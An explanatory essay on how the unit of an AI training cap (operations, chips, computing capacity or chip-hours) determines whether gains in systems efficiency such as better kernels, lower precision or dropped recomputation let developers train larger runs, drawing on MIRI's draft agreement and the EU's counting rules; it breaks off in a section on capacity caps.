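# How the unit of a training cap decides whether systems efficiency erodes it

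## Training caps and the efficiency of computing systems

A training cap is a rule that forbids AI training runs, or holdings of the resources that training needs, above a stated quantity. So far such caps exist mainly as proposals, most of them draft international agreements by groups that fear a catastrophe from advanced AI. A cap can be set in arithmetic operations, chips, hours of chip time, electricity or money. The unit affects how much training the cap allows over time, because engineers keep finding ways to get more arithmetic out of the same chip, hour, joule or dollar. Faster software lets a developer train a larger model under a cap on chips or money, but under a cap on operations it only brings the developer to the limit sooner.

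Whether governments would need to restrict research on software that makes computing systems more efficient may depend on what a training cap measures and what it leaves unlimited.

### What a training run is and how to measure one

A modern AI model is a neural network, which contains a very large number of numerical values called weights. It uses them in a fixed series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The weights start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. During training, a program runs text through the network, compares each guess with the word that came next, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. A large training run repeats this over trillions of words, using thousands of chips for weeks or months.

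Nearly all of that work is arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. One multiplication or addition of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a run's size is usually measured by its total number of FLOPs. According to the JOLT Digest (2026), a legal publication, the total depends on the amount and type of training data, the model's design and size, and the training method. More data means more rounds of arithmetic, and a bigger model means more arithmetic in each round. The total does not depend on how fast the machines were, so it can be used to compare runs on different hardware.

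Speed is measured separately, in FLOP/s, or operations per second. FLOP and FLOP/s differ as miles differ from miles per hour, but writers on AI policy often blur them. The law firm Fenwick, for instance, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, writes "10^20 FLOPs" for a threshold that concerns the speed of a data centre. "Compute" is an even looser word. Depending on context, it can refer to the hardware itself as well as to other things, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. A "compute cap" may therefore mean either of two very different rules, a limit on calculation or a limit on chips.

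### Why cap training at all

The most detailed case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms, so the draft limits the size of runs and bans some kinds of research.

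A cap on training operations limits a model's dangerous capabilities only indirectly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* uses one because a regulator can set and enforce it before training, whereas a developer learns what a model can do only afterward, which may be too late. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests of a finished model miss failures that nobody thought to test for. A cap on operations is also practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can look for.

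The cap's weak point is its threshold, because nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous system. MIRI acknowledges this and sets the limit low, at 10^24 FLOP, comparing the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, when the driver should brake. The limit is below the training totals of two widely used models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), and a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors.

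Not all opponents of superintelligence favour limits on hardware. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new American data centres because dangerous AI would still be possible under it. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence itself.

### Four factors that make up a run

The size of a training run is the product of four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

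C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip and U the utilization. The peak rate is the FLOP/s a chip could theoretically reach at a given numerical precision, which is the number of bits used for each number it stores and multiplies. Utilization is the share of that peak the run achieves, averaged over its whole length.

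For example, a developer might run 1,000 of NVIDIA's widely used H100 AI chips for 90 days.

| Factor | Base case | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| N, chips | 1,000 H100s | Buying or renting more chips |
| L, time | 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds | Waiting longer |
| H, peak rate | 989 trillion FLOP/s, in the 16-bit format BF16 | Lower precision; newer chips |
| U, utilization | 40% | Kernels, compilers, parallelism |

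The product 1,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 is about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This is somewhat less than DeepSeek-R1 took and less than a hundredth of what the largest runs of 2025 took.

At 40% utilization, the arithmetic units do only 40% of the work they could, and much of the loss is time spent waiting. A chip can multiply numbers far faster than it can fetch them from memory, so a step that does little arithmetic on each number fetched leaves the multipliers idle. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe this with a ratio called arithmetic intensity, the rate of arithmetic divided by the rate of memory operations. When the ratio is low, memory speed is the limit and a higher peak arithmetic rate helps little. Chips in a large run also wait for one another because they constantly exchange results over a network, and the whole cluster may stop when one machine fails.

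Engineers reduce this waiting by improving kernels, compilers and parallelism. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, and a good one uses each number fetched from memory as much as possible. A compiler translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, and can merge several steps so that intermediate results stay on the chip. Parallelism divides a model and its data among chips, and a better division reduces the traffic between them or overlaps it with useful arithmetic. All three kinds of improvement raise U without changing H.

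Lower precision raises H. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and the circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so a chip can hold more of them. An H100's peak rate is about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in the 8-bit format FP8, twice its rate in BF16. Lower precision also increases rounding error, which can spoil a run if engineers do not keep the sensitive steps in longer formats. New chips raise H as well, but a developer has to buy them, whereas it can change precision through software on the chips it already has.

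Suppose better kernels raise utilization in the base case from 40% to 60%. The developer can then finish the same 3.1 × 10^24 operations in 60 days instead of 90, or train for the full 90 days and reach 4.6 × 10^24, about 50% more. Switching to FP8 with utilization still at 40% would shorten the original run further, to 45 days, or raise the 90-day total to 6.2 × 10^24. In practice, utilization may fall after the switch, because faster multipliers spend more of their time waiting for data.

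The same arithmetic helps interpret other people's figures. MIRI writes that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which requires each chip to deliver about 990 trillion operations per second. That is the entire BF16 peak, which no real run sustains, or half the FP8 peak. The latter matches the 50% utilization in FP8 that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs. At the base case's precision and utilization, the same 16 chips would need about five years.

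### Systems efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and erosion

Systems efficiency is the number of operations that a given amount of hardware, time, energy or money delivers. Lower precision and anything that raises U improve it. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability each training operation yields. People often mean both when they talk about "more efficient training", but the two affect a cap differently.

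One example of systems efficiency is a faster program for attention, the step in which a language model weighs each word of a passage against the others. A simple program writes the full table of scores to the chip's main memory and then reads it back. A better one computes the scores block by block in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and never writes out the full table. Training produces the same model, apart from rounding, but the chips spend less time waiting for data.

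Algorithmic efficiency improves when, for example, a developer removes duplicated and garbled pages from the training data. The chips run just as fast for just as long, and all four factors stay the same, but the model is more capable. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that progress in algorithms cuts the operations needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year, and adds that more recent data suggest a much faster decline. Even at the threefold rate, a model that takes 3.1 × 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^24 a year from now and would then fit under MIRI's own limit.

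As algorithms improve, a cap permits more capable models whatever its unit, whether it is set at 10^24 operations or 1,000 chips. To counter this, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to lower the cap, and Scher and colleagues would forbid the research that produces the improvements.

Systems efficiency is the part where the unit makes a difference, and the name for that difference here is erosion. Erosion is growth in the largest run a cap permits, in operations, while the cap's number stays the same. By this definition better algorithms cause none, however much they weaken a cap in other ways, since the permitted run stays the same size. It is easy to see the contrast in the base case:

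- Under a rule that allows 1,000 H100s for 90 days, the largest permitted run is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization and 4.6 × 10^24 at 60%. The cap has eroded by a factor of 1.5, and nobody has touched its text.
- Under a rule that allows 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the largest permitted run is the same before and after. The developer does finish 30 days early, with a cluster free for other work.

An operation cap limits total training operations, as in the second rule. A hardware cap limits chips, computing capacity (the combined peak rate of a cluster) or chip-hours. A budget cap limits energy or money. Neither appears in the identity, but limiting either one limits chip time, so a gain in U yields more operations per joule or dollar, much as it does per hour of chip time.

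### Thresholds in law are triggers

Several laws already contain compute thresholds that resemble caps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must assess the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model and imposes transparency duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required reports on data centres with fast internal networks and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, as Fenwick describes.

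A developer who crosses one of these thresholds takes on duties but may carry on training. Some treaty proposals work the same way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, recommends a threshold that would trigger oversight. Erosion matters more for a cap, which is meant to stop training, because a loose cap may let someone lawfully train a model it was meant to prevent, whereas a trigger that is a little loose lets some developers avoid some paperwork.

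A US export rule of January 2025 came closer to a hardware cap. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, it strictly capped access to advanced AI chips for a middle tier of countries. But it limited what those countries could import rather than the size of any training run, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

### The caps proposed so far

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of the eight include numerical thresholds: the papers by Al Ramiah and by Scher, *A Narrow Path* (a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that aims to hold off extinction risk from AI for at least 20 years), and a 2025 proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish strict thresholds, above which an activity is illegal, from regulated ones, above which it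 needs a licence or monitoring.

| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

Post-training, in the second row, is the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant or agent.

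The proposals support most of the table, with two qualifications. The table presents 10^25 FLOP more firmly as a strict cap than Al Ramiah and colleagues do. They certainly want to stop runs above some threshold, but they mention that figure as an example of those in regulatory proposals, and say that crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny". Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s limits how fast a finished system may run and doesn't restrict training speed; his cap on training is 10^27 FLOP.

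The 16-H100 limit in the agreement by Scher and colleagues is an unusual hardware limit because a country may own far more chips in total, but may not keep a group of more than 16 outside monitored facilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose quotas on how many AI chips manufacturers may produce, but do not settle on a number. Limits in FLOP/s are also hardware limits because they restrict computing capacity. At the BF16 peak rate, 10^19 FLOP/s is about 10,000 H100s and 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000.

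All four proposals write their main prohibition in operations, and none limits chip-hours, energy or money. Aguirre would have developers report the energy and money that go into a system's outputs, but he caps neither. The base case would be legal under three of the four prohibitions on training operations. It would be illegal under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, because the 1,000 chips would reach that agreement's limit after 29 days at 40% utilization, or 20 days at 60%.

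## Caps on total operations, and what counts as an operation

An operation cap limits C, the total in the identity C = N × L × H × U, but doesn't limit the four factors individually. When a better kernel raises U, another factor has to fall to stay under the cap. This is usually L, the length of the run, so the run gets shorter but can't use more operations. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a developer has the 1,000 H100s of the base case. At 40% utilization, those chips reach the cap in 293 days. At 60% they reach it in 195 days, and in FP8 at 40% they reach it in 146.

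This claim is about the largest run the cap permits, and most developers train below that limit. A company that can spare its 1,000 chips for only 90 days will still train a 50% larger run with the better kernel, and a cap of 10^25 operations does not prevent this. Systems efficiency therefore lets more developers reach the limit, sooner and for less money, without changing the limit.

### Better algorithms weaken the cap

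Algorithmic efficiency does weaken an operation cap, as it weakens every other kind. The threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper found that the operations needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is closer to a factor of 2.7 a year than 3. It also found that better algorithms mattered less over that period than the growth of the training runs themselves.

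Newer estimates disagree widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) compares the 2024 figure with an estimate of 3.22 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. That estimate is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for better hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six times a year, a range from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for individual models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less training, and found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times. The median was about 10, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

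The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, the analysis fits a trend to the models that reached it with fewer operations than any earlier model. An average of the trends, with subjective weights, suggests that the operations needed fall about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. This rate applies to repeating what somebody has already done, and the operations needed for new capabilities may not fall as fast.

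Part of the disagreement may come from data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better training data could account for most of the measured gain, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions would shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach held data and model size fixed and found a gain of only about 1.6 times a year. He also separated gains that reduce the number of operations from software gains that don't, and the second kind looked relatively small. If that holds generally, most of the training time developers have saved came from reducing operations, which weakens an operation cap.

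The rate may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 scales, in logarithmic terms, to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer that nearly all language models now use. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, it suggests a gain of perhaps 20 times over ten years, compared with the 22,000 times implied by the 2024 estimate. A rate taken from the largest runs could therefore overstate the gains from better algorithms under a low cap, though even MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times larger than those small runs.

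The most recent evidence points to faster progress but gives no multiplier. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published in November on its models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs and better algorithms both lower the loss, and their effects can't be separated without knowing the size of each run.

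How much a cap erodes depends heavily on which estimate is right. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the original algorithms. At 10 times a year it would match one of 10^26 FLOP, and at 60 times a year one of 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which is above even the 10^27 FLOP that *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would forbid.

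A limit on loss would respond directly to better algorithms, since they lower the loss of a training run of any given size. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the equivalent curve for Anthropic but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The loss figure describes a model after its first stage of training, on raw text, and does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A cap on operations can cover both stages.

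### The European Union's counting rules

A regulator who caps operations has to explain how to count them. The most detailed official rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which helps developers work out whether they have crossed the AI Act's thresholds. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

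The European Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, and the rules appear not to have changed since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, gives the same threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model as the 2025 text. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the Act's threshold for systemic risk, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

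The annex offers two ways to estimate a run's total. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

This is the identity from the base case. In one of the annex's examples, training a language model took 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission multiplies that time by a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and a utilization of 50% to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

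P is the number of parameters, most of which are the network's weights, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains the six as the sum of the operations in two passes. The forward pass, which turns an input into a guess, takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, takes about four. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The base case's 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 7.3 trillion tokens.

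The second formula doesn't depend on chips or software. Installing a faster kernel changes neither P nor D, so the count stays the same. With the hardware formula, the count stays the same only if the developer measures U. The Commission's examples assume it is 50%. If the H100s in the example had actually reached 60%, the model would have taken 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the estimate would still be 6.5 × 10^23. A cap that relied on an assumed U would in practice limit chip-hours, so faster kernels would erode it.

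Developers may use either formula, or any other method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer who reports 10^25 FLOP may therefore have used anything from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25. If a cap had the same tolerance, the largest run could exceed it by up to 30%, but that margin would not grow over time, so it would not erode the cap.

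The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which gives counting rules on behalf of leading AI developers, sets a tighter standard. It accepts approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%. Outsiders can't be nearly as precise. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two formulas, with some inputs guessed, gave totals that differed by up to a factor of two.

The annex also specifies which operations count toward a training run. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data and keeps only the best 10 of every 100 samples, the operations used to generate all 100 count. Tests of the finished model do not count, and neither does exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. Training a parent model is also exempt when a developer uses its outputs to teach another model, a process called distillation. These exemptions do little harm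 when the threshold only triggers duties, but they would matter more in a cap. A developer could train a parent model up to the limit, then use the full allowance again to train a second model on its outputs. The exempt research is also a source of the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap.

### Nominal and executed operations

Even with perfect measurement, the two formulas can give different totals, because chips do not always perform exactly the operations that a model's mathematics requires. Nominal operations are those the mathematics requires, however the software carries them out. Executed operations are those the chips perform, including repeated work and excluding skipped work.

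The formula 6 · P · D estimates nominal operations. The hardware formula can estimate nominal or executed operations, depending on how U is defined. Erben and colleagues define utilization as the tokens a cluster processes per second divided by the most it could process, given the model's design, which gives a nominal count. Measuring utilization with a meter on each chip that recorded every multiplication would give a count of executed operations. The Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" but does not define it.

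The difference determines whether improving kernels can enlarge a permitted run. Nominal operations are a sensible measure of the permitted run when comparing the two kinds of cap, because they depend on the model and its data.

Recomputation is the largest case in ordinary practice. In the forward pass, each layer of a network produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all can fill a chip's memory, so engineers often keep some and calculate the rest a second time. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, a guide to its training software, describes this as trading extra compute for lower memory use. A developer who recomputes everything runs the forward pass twice, which raises the count from six operations per weight and token to eight.

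A cap of 3.1 × 10^24 executed operations would then permit a run of only 2.3 × 10^24 nominal operations. If the developer later found enough memory to store the activations, it could stop recomputing them and do a third more training under the same cap. Under a nominal cap, the repeated work doesn't count, so eliminating it saves time but doesn't allow a larger run. An executed count could also discourage recomputation where it is useful for more than saving memory. *Min-cut optimal(*) recomputation (i.e. activation checkpointing) with AOTAutograd*, a post on the developer forum of the AI software PyTorch, reports that recomputation can reduce running time as well as memory use if the compiler merges steps.

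FlashAttention, the block-by-block attention kernel that Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, repeats some calculations mainly for speed. It never stores the full table of attention scores, so it has to calculate them again for the backward pass. This raises the number of large matrix multiplications for attention in each layer from six in a simple program (two forward and four backward) to seven. FlashAttention is still much faster because it moves far less data.

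The seventh multiplication's effect on a run's total depends on attention's share of the work, which 6 · P · D leaves out. A typical transformer layer has about 12w² weights, where w is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. The forward pass therefore takes about 24w² operations per token. Comparing the token with n others and combining the results requires about 4nw more. Attention thus increases the total by a fraction n/(6w), which is a sixth if the passages are 8,192 tokens long and the width is also 8,192. In that case FlashAttention raises the executed total by about 2%. An executed cap would then permit a run about 2% smaller than it would without FlashAttention, while a nominal cap would permit the same run.

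Other kernels skip work. A language model predicting the next word may use only the words before it, so almost half of the table of attention scores is masked, or ignored. A simple kernel calculates the whole table and discards the masked half, while a better one never calculates that half. With 8,192-token passages, skipping it cuts the executed total by about 7%, which allows a run about 8% larger under a cap on executed operations. With 131,072-token passages and the same model width, attention accounts for most of the work, and the permitted run would grow by 57%.

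Under a nominal cap, the amount of training allowed would not grow when a kernel skips the masked half of the attention matrix, provided the rule specifies whether that half counts as part of the model's mathematics. The rule can include or exclude it, as long as the choice stays the same when the kernel changes.

Leaving attention out of 6 · P · D makes little difference for most models. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. They recommend a finer formula if training shifts mainly to passages longer than 100,000 tokens.

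The Commission's safeguard, a footnote to the annex, appears to contain a mistake. It treats attention as negligible when a model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Practically every language model meets that condition, even one that spends most of its operations on attention. The context length should be compared with the model's width instead. Once a kernel skips the masked half, attention adds a fraction n/(12w) to the count of other operations, where n is the context length in tokens and w is the width. That fraction is small when the width is well above a twelfth of the context length.

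A way to multiply matrices with fewer operations would save work throughout the network. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two matrices, each divided into four blocks, using seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. His method requires extra additions, but they add little work when the matrices are large. Applying one round of it to every matrix multiplication in a run would cut executed operations by up to an eighth, so a cap on executed operations would permit a run up to 14% larger. Two rounds would permit a run up to 31% larger. Developers rarely train this way because the method adds memory traffic and rounding error, and the matrix circuits in AI chips suit the ordinary method.

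Strassen's method also shows that a nominal count needs a convention. A developer could argue that the mathematics of a neural network specifies which matrices are multiplied together, but not how many multiplications are used to compute each product. The factor of six in 6 · P · D assumes the ordinary method of matrix multiplication, and a cap would have to state that assumption.

| Change to the software | Executed operations | Permitted run, nominal cap | Permitted run, executed cap |
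|---|---|---|---|
| Stop recomputing all activations | Down 25% | Same | Up 33% |
| Adopt FlashAttention | Up about 2% | Same | Down about 2% |
| Skip the masked half of attention | Down about 7% | Same | Up about 8% |
| One round of Strassen's method | Down up to 12.5% | Same | Up to 14% larger |

The attention figures in the table assume a width and passage length of 8,192.

The central claim therefore holds fully only for a cap on nominal operations. Kernel work can erode a cap on executed operations, but only to a limited extent, because a developer can drop recomputation or skip the masked half of attention only once. These gains don't compound from year to year as algorithmic progress does.

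Existing rules lean towards a nominal count but don't fully adopt one. The Commission excludes "recomputation of activations to save memory", which arguably covers FlashAttention too, since that kernel recalculates scores instead of storing them. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes recomputation, reasoning that it saves memory but doesn't make the resulting model more capable. Neither has a rule for multiplications that a kernel avoids. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bases its count on "the number of mathematical operations done", which seems to mean executed operations. Taken literally, this would let a developer who stopped recomputing train up to a third more under the same cap. MIRI acknowledges that operation counting is still technically ambiguous and needs more precise definitions.

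### When a faster kernel becomes a different model

All the changes in the table leave the network's output the same, apart from rounding, but some other shortcuts change it. For example, a program might skip the masked half of the attention table and also every pair of words that seems unlikely to matter. This saves more work, but the same weights now produce a different output from the same input, so the developer has changed the model. The nominal count also falls, so the developer can use the saved operations for more data or more weights without exceeding the cap.

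Sparse models save operations this way on a large scale. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the weights that are active for each token. By that rule, a model with 700 billion weights, 70 billion of them active, takes as many operations per token as an ordinary model with 70 billion weights. Training either one on 7.3 trillion tokens would take the 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP of the base case, but counting all the weights would raise the larger model's total to 3.1 × 10^25. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers 6 · P · D only for some dense models (dense models use every weight for every token). For other designs, a developer can count the operations in one full pass and multiply by the number of passes.

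If the sparse model is more capable than the dense one, the developer has gained algorithmic efficiency. This weakens the cap but does not erode it, because the largest permitted run is still 3.1 × 10^24 operations.

NVIDIA's 2:4 sparsity is harder to classify. It sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, and special circuits on the chip skip them. Like systems work, it relies on particular hardware and raises speed, but a network with half its weights at zero will generally give different answers from the original. Erben and colleagues count only the operations on non-zero weights, so they treat it as a change of model. A hardware-based estimate then needs a peak rate that excludes the skipped multiplications. Manufacturers' figures for sparse arithmetic usually include them, which would double the count. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying the non-sparse rate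 when they rate chips.

### Numerical precision

Lower precision changes the model slightly through rounding, but it mainly speeds up training. It allows a larger run under the cap only if an operation on shorter numbers counts for less than one on longer numbers.

The Commission says developers should count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum has the same rule because it regards the total number of operations as the main driver of capability, although it acknowledges that the underlying workload differs. Erben and colleagues similarly argue that precision makes only a marginal difference to capability among models trained with the same number of operations. Under equal counting, a cap of 10^24 permits 10^24 operations in any format. If training in 4-bit numbers turned out to yield much less capability per operation, the rule would be stricter than necessary,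 which is better for a safety limit than being too lenient.

Two details could still undo this. First, a cap that mentioned only floating-point operations might, if read literally, miss a run in 8-bit integers. The Forum's brief covers integer arithmetic as well. Second, the hardware formula needs the peak rate for the format the developer actually used. A developer who trained on H100s in FP8 but declared BF16 would halve the count. When a chip runs work in several formats and the records don't show how much was done in each, Erben and colleagues would apply the peak rate of the shortest format to all of it, accepting that this may overstate the total.

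Scher and colleagues have a more elaborate rule. They convert a run's operations into equivalent operations in FP16, the standard 16-bit format, and count either that figure or the plain total in the format used, whichever is higher. They don't explain the conversion in their definition, but the natural reading is that operations scale with bit length, the method used to rate chips in the same article of the draft. One FP32 operation would then equal two in FP16, and one FP8 operation would equal half of one.

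For a run of 10^24 operations, the rule then works as follows:

- In FP32, the equivalent is 2 × 10^24, which is higher than the plain total, so the run counts double and breaks the limit.
- In FP16, both figures are 10^24.
- In FP8, the equivalent is 0.5 × 10^24, so the plain total of 10^24 counts.
- In FP4, the equivalent is 0.25 × 10^24, and again the plain total counts.

Lower precision gains the developer nothing, and higher precision uses up the allowance faster. A different conversion, such as one based on speed on a particular chip, could change the FP32 figure. It would make no difference to FP8 or FP4 as long as operations in those formats converted to less than one FP16 operation each.

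The draft is unclear about how to count runs that mix formats, as most do. Suppose half of a run's operations are in FP32 and half in FP8. If the comparison applies to the whole run, the run counts as its equivalent, which is 1.25 times the plain total. If it applies to each operation separately, the FP32 half counts double and the FP8 half counts in full, so the run counts as 1.5 times the plain total. The gap would usually be much smaller, because the work that modern training leaves in FP32 is mostly element-by-element arithmetic, which Erben and colleagues consider negligible beside the matrix multiplications.

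A simpler rule would weight every operation by its bit length, without comparing the result to the plain total. An FP8 operation would count as half and an FP4 operation as a quarter. The table shows the largest run, in actual operations, that a cap of 10^24 would permit under each rule.

| Format | Equal counting | Rule of Scher and colleagues | Weighting by bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 × 10^24 | 0.5 × 10^24 | 0.5 × 10^24 |
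| FP16 or BF16 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| FP8 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| FP4 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |

If operations were weighted by bit width, a developer could double the size of a run under the same cap by moving from BF16 to FP8, or quadruple it by moving to FP4. The cap would erode even though it was still expressed in operations.

Weighting operations by bit length is useful for rating chips. Scher and colleagues measure a chip's capacity as its operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 scores 15,840 in FP16, from 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and practically the same in FP8, where it does twice as many at 8 bits. Inspectors who limit the size of a cluster therefore don't need to know which format its owner plans to use. But the same property makes weighting a poor rule for training runs. At 40%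 utilization, the base case's 1,000 H100s reach a weighted total of 3.1 × 10^24 in 90 days in either BF16 or FP8, but in FP8 they do twice as many actual operations, 6.2 × 10^24. Better kernels still would not allow more training under such a cap, because any rise in utilization raises the weighted count in proportion.

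## Caps on chips, computing capacity and chip-hours

A hardware cap fixes some of the factors in C = N × L × H × U and leaves the rest to the developer. It usually doesn't limit utilization, because a chip that spends half its time waiting for data counts the same as one that is always busy. Better kernels therefore allow a larger training run under the same cap. Whether a developer can also gain by training for longer, buying faster chips or lowering the precision depends on the type of hardware cap.

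### Number of chips

The simplest hardware cap limits the number of chips, N. Suppose a rule allows a developer 1,000 AI chips and sets no time limit. At the base case's precision and utilization, 1,000 H100s do 3.1 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, 1.2 × 10^25 in a year and 3.7 × 10^25 in three years. Since a longer run always uses more operations, the cap sets no maximum run size, and erosion is meaningful only for a run of some fixed length.

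Developers do have a reason not to train for years. If a developer has to settle on its algorithms at the start and finish by a fixed date, starting a month earlier adds a month of operations but means that all of them use algorithms that are a month older. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. That is about 11 months if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and about 5 months if they become 10 times as efficient. The calculation is rough, since developers can change some of their methods partway through.

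If research on algorithms stopped, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues intends, this reason to end a training run early would disappear. A developer limited only by a chip count would then do best to keep its chips training for as long as they lasted. A chip cap combined with a research ban therefore needs a time limit more than a chip cap alone does.

A cap on the number of chips also doesn't limit each chip's peak rate. NVIDIA's B200, the successor to the H100, has a peak of about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, so 1,000 of them would do 7.0 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization. A rule could count the B200 as one chip or two, because it consists of two large pieces of silicon joined in one package. Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer. A cap on the number of chips would reward manufacturers for putting as much computing power as possible into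 each chip.

### Computing capacity

A capacity cap avoids this problem by limiting N × H, the combined peak rate of a cluster. The base case's 1,000 H100s have a capacity of 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A developer who replaced them with B200s could use only about 440, and the 90-day run would stay at 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The agreement by Scher and colleagues limits small clusters this way, to 16 H100s or the equivalent in other chips.

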